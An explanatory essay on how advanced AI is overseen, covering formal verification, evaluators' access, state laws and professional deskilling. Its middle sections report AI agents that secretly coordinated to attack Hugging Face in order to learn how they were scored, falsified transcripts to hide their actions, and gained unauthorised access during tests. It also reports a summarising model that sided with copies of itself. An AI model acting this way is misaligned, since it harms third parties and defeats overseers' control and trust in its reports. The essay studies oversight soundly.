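Tao also wants mathematicians to change what they reward. McBurnett quotes Tao's argument that proofs used to be scarce and will soon be abundant, so mathematicians should care less about who proves a theorem first and more about "proof digestion", which includes refereeing and explaining proofs. Tao most values the stage at which a theorem is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". On 20 November he ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well they had been digested. He put a readable proof about fluids first, a readable but incomplete one second, and the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, last.

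Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT expect this to change what mathematicians do. In the essay that McBurnett describes, they compare the credit mathematicians get for new theorems to gold in a city where strangers have just arrived with a philosopher's stone. Once anyone can make gold, it stops working as money. Mathematicians would then earn recognition for deep understanding, judgment and communication, including teaching and exposition, which have traditionally brought little credit. Etingof, who has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, says he held his views before he started that work. Their proposal would give people a reason to keep understanding mathematics, though it may not reassure the many young mathematicians who worry about their careers.

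### What carries over to overseeing AI

The Riemann case comes close to what Drexler hopes for, because people could safely use the work of an AI they neither trusted nor understood. They had decided what would count as success before the AI delivered its answer, and they had programs that could check an answer of any length. Dividing the work into parts was also no longer a problem, because each intermediate result in Lean is written with its exact assumptions, and the software checks that those assumptions hold wherever another result uses it. If all the parts pass and fit together, the whole proof is sound, however many parts it has.

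Overseers can use this method where they can state exactly what they want. A health ministry could ask an AI for a delivery schedule with a formal proof that no clinic receives more vaccine than its freezers can hold. The proof would be only as reliable as the ministry's figures for each freezer. It also wouldn't show that the schedule was fair or that people would come to the clinics, because no exact statement captures those aims and so a kernel can't check whether a plan meets them.

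A formal proof that a system meets its specification can give false comfort if the specification is wrong. Suppose engineers had proved that the 737 MAX's MCAS software always pushed the nose down when its sensor reported an approaching stall. Even a correct proof would not have stopped the software from following a faulty sensor. Someone still had to ask whether one sensor should be able to push the nose down, just as someone had to notice that Karazoupis's statement was not Goldbach's conjecture.

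Most oversight of AI therefore resembles the Yang–Mills committee's work more than the Lean community's. The committee had to decide whether something that had passed a test was what people wanted, and it had advantages that a ministry would lack. Physicists had studied the theory for decades, the claim was exact enough to formalise, and the committee could take a month. Even so, OpenAI had supplied both the proof and the theorem that was supposed to test it, and the committee found the weakness only because it knew the subject well enough to write its own tests.

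## How oversight of the most advanced AI is divided today

The Yang–Mills committee could write its own tests because it had OpenAI's whole proof. People who oversee the strongest AI models rarely have such complete access, because the companies that build the models hold most of the evidence about them. Everyone else depends on what the companies choose to share or what the law makes them disclose.

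### Who can see what

Inside a company, training teams know which data and rewards shaped a model, but they can't tell from those what the model learned. Interpretability researchers study the model's internal workings to find out, but so far they can explain only parts of them.

Several organisations outside the company test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. They include METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people in charge of them; and the British government's AI Security Institute. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors the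 model, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

| Who | What they can see | What they take on trust | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training teams | Training data, rewards and records | That the model learned what they meant to teach it | Nothing, unless managers agree to stop or delay a model |
| Interpretability researchers | The network's internal workings | That the parts they can explain are the ones that matter | Nothing, unless managers act on their findings |
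| METR and Apollo Research | Whatever the company agrees to show them | That the company's records are complete | Nothing, though they can publish criticism or leave |
| UK AI Security Institute | How a model behaves in the institute's own tests | How the company trained the model and uses it internally | Little, since companies share models by agreement |
| Auditors | Documents, and sometimes systems and staff | That the documents match what people do | Whatever their contract or the law provides |
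| State regulators | Published safety plans and incident reports | That companies notice incidents and report them fully | Reports, and fines for breaking the law |
| Courts | Evidence that the two sides present | Experts' explanations of that evidence | Documents, testimony and changes in conduct, once somebody sues |

The people with the most access to information about advanced AI have the least power to compel the companies that build it. A judge can order a company to hand over its records but may need an expert to explain them, and many of the best-qualified experts work for AI companies.

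### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

Before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring their test.

The three outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data, so they spent six days there in all. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

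OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, but METR could tell readers if it thought something important was missing.

By their last visit, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the model that about 95% of the attacking agents were running. OpenAI had deactivated that model and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

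Many of the transcripts were very long. If each contained two million words, three people reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every working day would need about 29 years to finish them. The investigators therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading and pick out passages for people to inspect. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

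GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. When it read the transcripts, it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had been plainly malicious and deceptive. Goel and colleagues had found that AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, and GPT-5.6 Sol was sometimes reading about copies of itself. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it could detect a lie.

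The investigators still worked out the order of events. They showed that the agents had cooperated on a large scale, and that agents had joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. They also found that some agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all in small and obvious trials, though METR might have missed subtler ones.

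The investigators estimated how much they were missing by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Hugging Face's account of when it cut the agents off also agreed with the transcripts. These checks make the outline of events more believable than the individual stories, many of which AI had selected and summarised.

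Some events remained unexplained, such as why so many agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, but the largest gaps came from the limits on the investigation. METR had recently argued that a full investigation should ask whether particular training had caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reported that this could take weeks or months. The agreement with OpenAI covered neither question. It also left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

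One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. The investigators could not pursue this, so they could describe what the agents did but not how OpenAI came to build agents that behaved this way.

METR also acknowledges that it wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some decisions about wording and redactions. It stands by its conclusions, but an investigator that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to soften its criticism.

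A court could go further than METR, which had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The state's lawyers can ask a judge to make OpenAI produce documents about those safeguards.

### When a developer examines itself

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic published the results of a search through its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. In September Anthropic added a fourth case and concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to conceal their actions.

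Anthropic could search far more material than any outside reviewer. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the AI agents Anthropic used to scan 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, about 370,000 times as many as METR's team had from OpenAI, and found no other incidents. This is reassuring only if the wider search could detect the kinds of incident that the first one missed.

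Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, which an outside body found. While running its own tests, the UK AI Security Institute saw Claude Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic left this incident out of its September assessment and said it would analyse it later.

The assessment was unflattering to Anthropic's models, which makes it more credible. But Anthropic chose the cases and the method, and decided what counted as misbehaviour. It has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. As written, the agreement allows broader access than OpenAI gave.

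### Evaluators inside the company

In October Anthropic went further and gave a METR team much the same access as its own employees. The team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

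METR had already started work there in August, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, with about 15 interviews. That is roughly half a person-year, compared with about 100 person-years for the physics article Hardwig discusses.

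The evaluators learned things that the public could not. Anthropic said in its published risk report for August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version, which METR read, described a speed-up greater than a factor of 2 as plausible. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

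METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR said an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and imprecise survey of how staff used the models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

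Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to say so, so readers at least know how much they are missing. Understanding has spread from the company to a handful of evaluators, but other experts cannot check their reasoning.

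Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standards of independence for accountants, and thinks it has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

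This is a strong objection to treating METR as a regulator, but a weaker one to giving it access, because the evaluators found fault with Anthropic's reports and said so.

More authority would not solve another problem, raised in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), a personal essay by one of the Hugging Face investigators. Cotra argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Financial auditors can apply accounting rules that other accountants know, but AI evaluators often have to rely on judgment. If the evidence is secret, nobody else can learn from that judgment or correct it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting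 harder to measure.

### What the state laws require

Three American states have started to write this division of work into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they have most of the expertise. The state also gives government bodies the power to check what the companies say.

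New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for any company above that threshold. Illinois has passed a similar law. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

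A published framework mostly gives outsiders a record of what a company has promised, so they can complain if the company breaks its promise. But a company could publish an excellent framework that few of its own engineers understand. *Trust but Verify* lists questions that California has yet to settle, including how detailed these frameworks should be.

Incident reports are more useful because they show officials where to look. But a report written within 72 hours can do little more than alert them that something has happened. METR's team had only about 285 transcripts on its first two visits to OpenAI, compared with about 1,300 by the third, and OpenAI was still revising its own account weeks after the attack. Someone in the state government would have to keep asking questions and know which ones to ask. *Trust but Verify* says California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation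 and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

The Illinois audits could merely check paperwork, such as whether a company has a monitoring policy and a manager signed it, or they could reveal something about the system by planting harmful actions to see whether the monitors notice. Hiring an independent adviser is not enough, as the Nimrod's safety case showed. Illinois could also require comprehension audits like those Bodkin and colleagues propose.

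### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

At the federal level, oversight consists mostly of companies' promises. In September, several companies signed a White House accord that covers internal monitoring, outside reviews and oversight by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

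*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would make some of these practices mandatory. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The phrase usually means that an industry has shaped regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost companies that have none. But the proposal would also slow Anthropic down, and lawmakers could exempt small developers, as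 New York does with its revenue threshold.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) raises nearly the opposite objection. He agrees that companies need regulation, but asks whether the industry should police itself, especially when the person proposing the plan runs the company that is winning the race.

Embedded evaluators could be captured too, even under a well-meant law, if the company chose them and decided what they could publish. METR's admission about its wording shows that such pressure can affect even people who are trying to be fair. A law could reduce the pressure by having a regulator appoint the evaluators, guarantee their access and decide which redactions are justified. They would resemble bank supervisors much more closely than METR's team does.

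Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal AI legislation has largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

### Who puts the pieces together?

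METR has come closest to comparing companies with one another. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk of AI agents inside the companies starting to operate without permission. But this was a one-month pilot, and the companies took part by choice.

Nobody has the job of assembling everything known about a single incident. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI knew how it had trained the agents, METR's team had studied their reasoning, and Hugging Face knew what had happened on its servers. OpenAI used METR's findings in its report, but METR did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. From January, a similar incident could also produce one report to California and another to New York, and neither state would necessarily learn what the other had asked.

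The Joint Authorities Technical Review did this kind of work for the 737 MAX after two crashes. A permanent body for AI would need the legal power to question the training team, the outside evaluators and the victims together, but it would not need to understand every part of a model. It could then ask whether training the agents to collaborate had made them more willing to join an attack. OpenAI may be able to answer that from its training records, but METR had no authority to ask for them.

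## Whether shared understanding survives when AI does the specialists' work

A body that investigated AI incidents would need staff who know how companies train models, and most people who know that learned it by training models. Other overseers also learned by doing the work. The Yang–Mills committee could write its own tests because its members knew such theories from their own research. OPERA's physicists could trace an impossible result to a loose cable because they ran the clock themselves. They did that work because somebody needed it done, not to prepare for overseeing anyone.

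If shared understanding is a by-product of work, it may fade when AI does the work, and the loss could be slow and hard to see. Suppose a health agency employs 300 specialists whose careers last 30 years, so ten retire each year. If AI does the junior work and the agency stops hiring, it will still have 200 specialists after ten years. But even the newest of them will have been there for a decade, and none will have trained a beginner in that time. It would also get harder each year to find Koskinen's responsible person, who understands a system well enough to answer for it.

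### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can therefore influence an institution by refusing to cooperate, as well as by voting or complaining. If AI can do the work more cheaply, institutions can prosper without people's cooperation and have less reason to look after people's interests. This could happen gradually, without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough.

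The argument applies to oversight inside AI companies. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but employees can report only what they have seen and understood. A manager who wants to ignore a safety problem must currently persuade or silence the engineers who know about it, but may not have to if AI agents do the engineers' work.

The need for people's labour is one of several things that give them influence over institutions. Slaveholding societies needed the labour of enslaved people and still treated them badly. Pensioners who no longer work do well in many democracies because they vote and have families who care about them. Kulveit's argument is therefore strongest where people have little influence besides their labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues think people can avoid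 this outcome, but only with considerable research, regulation and international cooperation.

### When every check needs the same judgment

An institution that wants to supervise AI must also be able to judge it. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Nobody needed to state the assumption, because until now both groups have been human.

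Oversight of central banks assumes that legislators and their staff economists can tell whether the bank is doing its job. Politicians let the bank set interest rates independently, but it publishes minutes, its leaders answer questions from legislators, and politicians can replace those leaders. If the minutes are vague, legislators can still ask hard questions, and if the answers are poor, they can press for a new governor. But if legislators and their economists couldn't judge the bank's work, they would learn little from the minutes or the answers and would not know when to replace anyone, so all three checks would fail together.

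Rost applies this to a single superintelligent system that has a limited role in government and that humans could in principle suspend or replace. He assumes it is at least trying to do its job. People might still judge it by its record, as they judge a central bank, but a system far more capable than its overseers could foresee and influence the measures they used. Possibly only the system could tell whether those measures captured what people cared about.

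Rost accepts that several systems with different aims, each checking the others, might change some of his conclusions. He also separates reasoning people cannot see, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning they could not follow even with full access. Only the second kind defeats oversight permanently. A critic could say that he guaranteed his conclusion by using democratic theories that require citizens to follow their rulers' reasons. Rost replies that some existing institutions do well on the same tests and others do badly.

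Rost is concerned with AI becoming too capable for its overseers, but the gap can also widen because the overseers lose expertise. A legislature that stopped employing economists would soon have trouble overseeing even an ordinary central bank.

### How much of the work AI already does

AI companies are the first place to look for this change, because their staff hand so much work to their own models. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the code its staff contributed in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). Engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If an engineer needed half an hour a day to reread her code in 2024, she would now need more than 22 hours.

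The share of code Claude writes is a poor measure of who does the thinking, because an engineer may decide what to build and leave only the coding to Claude. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic tried to measure this more directly and estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so Claude helped assess its own contribution.

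OpenAI measured completed tasks instead. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that its agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, counting only tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to assign, so this does not mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. They may also assign harder tasks as the agents improve, in which case the rise understates the progress.

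None of these figures measures how much the staff still understand. An engineer who directs Claude closely may understand as much as before. But junior researchers learn what a healthy training run looks like through the routine work of watching runs, and that is the job OpenAI's agents do best.

### Knowledge that nobody practises

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that building a nuclear weapon takes *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. American weapons designers told them in interviews that computer simulations did not remove the need for judgment about how a real bomb would behave. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped designing and testing weapons and trained no successors, the world could in an important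 sense "uninvent" the bomb, even with the physics still in textbooks.

They also looked at how the bomb spread. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but Soviet scientists did not test a copy until 1949. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, although several of its scientists had worked on the American one. These delays are imperfect evidence for tacit knowledge, because both countries also had to build reactors to make the plutonium.

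A later American case is clearer. When the United States began refurbishing old warheads in the 2000s, it could no longer make a material used in them, code-named Fogbank. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Engineers eventually worked out how to make Fogbank again. Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, explained that the new process had removed an impurity present in the original material. The impurity was essential, but the original workers had not known that it mattered. Their method had worked for years because they repeated the same steps, though none of them fully understood it.

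Knowledge should last longer in less secretive fields. Mathematicians can learn from textbooks, open libraries and colleagues around the world, whereas bomb designers cannot publish their work. When people lost the skill to make Fogbank, a substance used in nuclear warheads, the loss became obvious as soon as somebody needed more of the material. But if AI keeps supplying the product, nobody gets that warning before the AI makes a mistake, and by then people can no longer recognise the mistake.

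### Do experts get worse?

Medicine offers the most direct evidence on whether experts lose a skill that AI takes over. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool then switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before and after it arrived. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in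 145 of 648 (22.4%). Allowing for chance, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

The rate on days with AI was 25.3%, not clearly different from the rate before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit, because they compared it with doctors whose unaided performance AI had already weakened.

However, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that the number of examinations also nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may simply have been tired. He doubts that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the clinics take more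 patients from their waiting lists. That may have changed the mix of patients, although adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall. In reply to letters about the study, the researchers said they had designed it to generate hypotheses and not to settle the question.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such deskilling in this study alone. A larger Norwegian trial has since failed to find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a growth at least 5 millimetres across:

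| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. But three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That group also had well over a year to improve between the two phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

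The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues, including Yuichi Mori, who also worked on the Polish study, suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors no longer have the tool. That would reassure hospitals planning to stop using AI, but it would help much less with oversight, because people have to oversee AI while they are using it.

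### Learning a skill with AI

The endoscopists had learned their skill long before AI arrived, but beginners may never acquire it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a programming library none had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the complete answer. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

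InfoQ (2026) reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find and explain a fault. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

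How people used AI also seemed to matter. Groups that asked it to explain ideas or the code it wrote averaged between 65% and 86%, while groups that relied on it to write or fix the code averaged between 24% and 39%. But each group had only two to seven members, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

A quiz taken minutes after a short task cannot show whether the gap lasts. But the assistant was an older model, GPT-4o, and the programmers using it had to work out what to ask. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use agents that need fewer instructions.

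Larger studies suggest the same thing but cannot establish the cause. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those who had qualified for elite contests. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it, and people asked more often when help was cheap. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), better evidence is scarce because datasets with millions of users rarely record what anybody learned, and experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

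### Who will want to be a specialist?

A profession can also lose its skills because young people choose not to join it. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), three MIT researchers, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed 268 graduate students and recent PhDs in mathematics from nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI released its 722 papers and anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

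The survey recorded people's expectations rather than actual departures, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. The 70% figure also doesn't show how far each person's chances of staying fell. Suppose everyone had started with a 50% chance of staying. If 70% of them now put it at 45%, mathematics would lose an extra 3.5 people in every hundred, compared with an extra 28 if they put it at 10%.

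Losses on the larger scale would be hard to reverse, because someone who starts a doctorate now might need 15 or 20 years to be ready to sit on something like the Yang–Mills committee. Rewarding mathematicians for explaining proofs, as Etingof and Gerovitch propose, might keep some of them in the field, but it would have to persuade people who are choosing careers now.

### A model of knowledge collapse

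Each of these choices can make sense for the person who makes it and still leave everyone worse off. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, build a mathematical model of how this could happen. They assume that a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. A doctor, for example, has to know how a disease works, which is general knowledge that all doctors can share, and what is wrong with a particular patient.

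A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about both the patient and medicine in general. She does it mainly to treat the patient, but she also adds a little to the knowledge doctors share. If AI diagnoses the patient, she has less reason to work out the problem herself. The patient may do better, but other doctors learn nothing from the case. Meanwhile, their shared knowledge goes out of date because diseases and treatments change.

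In the model, the stock of general knowledge changes from one period to the next like this:

1 / (next stock) = 1 / (current stock + new knowledge) + rate of change

The new knowledge comes from human effort, and the rate of change measures how quickly old knowledge goes out of date. If the stock is 4, people add 1 and the rate of change is 0.05, the next stock is 1 ÷ (1/(4 + 1) + 0.05), which is 4 again. If AI leads people to halve their effort, they add only 0.5. The stock drops to about 3.7 in the next period and eventually settles at about 2.9.

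The stock of general knowledge may not settle there, because people also put in less effort when they have less general knowledge to build on. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that information about a patient is worthless to a doctor who does not understand the disease. When the stock is small, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. But if people cut their effort by more than three quarters when the stock halves, it keeps shrinking until no general knowledge is left.

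This trap exists only if effort is very *elastic*, meaning that people reduce it sharply when it benefits them less. A 1% fall in the benefit has to reduce effort by more than 4%, so a 10% fall would reduce it by over a third. Even then, a society that starts with plenty of general knowledge can keep it if its AI is only moderately accurate. Above a certain accuracy, general knowledge collapses however much the society starts with. If effort is less elastic, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but not to zero.

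Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured how elastic this effort is. They also argue that people may use the time AI saves to work on harder problems, which could add more to general knowledge than the old work did. If people did this systematically, the mechanism would fail. Some evidence fits the model. On Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. But programmers may have been having the same discussions in private.

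Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Each group of people makes one decision and then leaves, so no older person can teach a younger one. This omission matters because tacit knowledge survives through apprenticeship. But experienced people can pass on only what they have practised, and MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that tacit knowledge is lost when a generation goes without practice.

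Acemoglu and colleagues consider a case in which AI creates general knowledge, which they think is realistic where a machine can check the results, as with formal proofs. In that case general knowledge never disappears, although more accurate AI advice still reduces human effort. This is more reassuring about knowledge than about oversight, because people could use a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding it.

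### Can AI teach its own overseers?

AI can both do specialists' work and explain it. An AI tutor that has more time for each learner and stays available after experts retire might preserve skills better than a few busy experts. There is some evidence for this in medicine. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists trained with AI to those trained without it. The AI-trained group did better on measures of quality when they later worked independently, but the study included only six doctors.

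Pedersen and colleagues had expected the same result. Their less experienced doctors did find more growths while using AI, but the improvement did not clearly last once they stopped, so the AI had not taught them much. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers who asked the AI for explanations did about as well on the quiz as those who had no AI, and a few did better. AI can also write readable accounts of work that no human did, as with the Riemann proof.

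AI can probably teach people who set out to learn, but it is less clear how many will try to learn when the same system can give them the finished answer. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers in their study to work as fast as they could and paid them all the same, conditions similar to those of a salaried job with deadlines.

### From producing to checking

Specialists might also stop doing the work and become good at checking it. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change in the Polish study's endoscopists as "skill reallocation". When AI reliably spots growths, doctors may focus less on spotting them and more on examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do about each one. Van de Sande and colleagues think this shift becomes dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong.

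The Polish results do not show whether the doctors' attention moved in this way. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination stayed almost the same. That is consistent with doctors having kept the more important skill, but they found too few of these growths for anyone to be sure.

People have moved from doing work to checking it before. Accountants who use software rarely add up columns by hand, but they can still tell when a company's books look wrong. Mathematicians certified the Riemann proof without having found it. However, the experts who had vetted its statement knew number theory from working on it, and accountants learn what normal books look like by preparing them. Nobody has studied a profession whose members have only checked an AI's work. The closest evidence is discouraging, because Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in debugging,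 the skill that someone checking code needs most.

### Compulsory practice

Hospitals could require doctors to keep practising their skills without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI switched off, and to measure how well doctors perform with and without it. Airlines already do something similar. Their pilots supervise an autopilot for most of a flight but regularly practise emergencies in a simulator.

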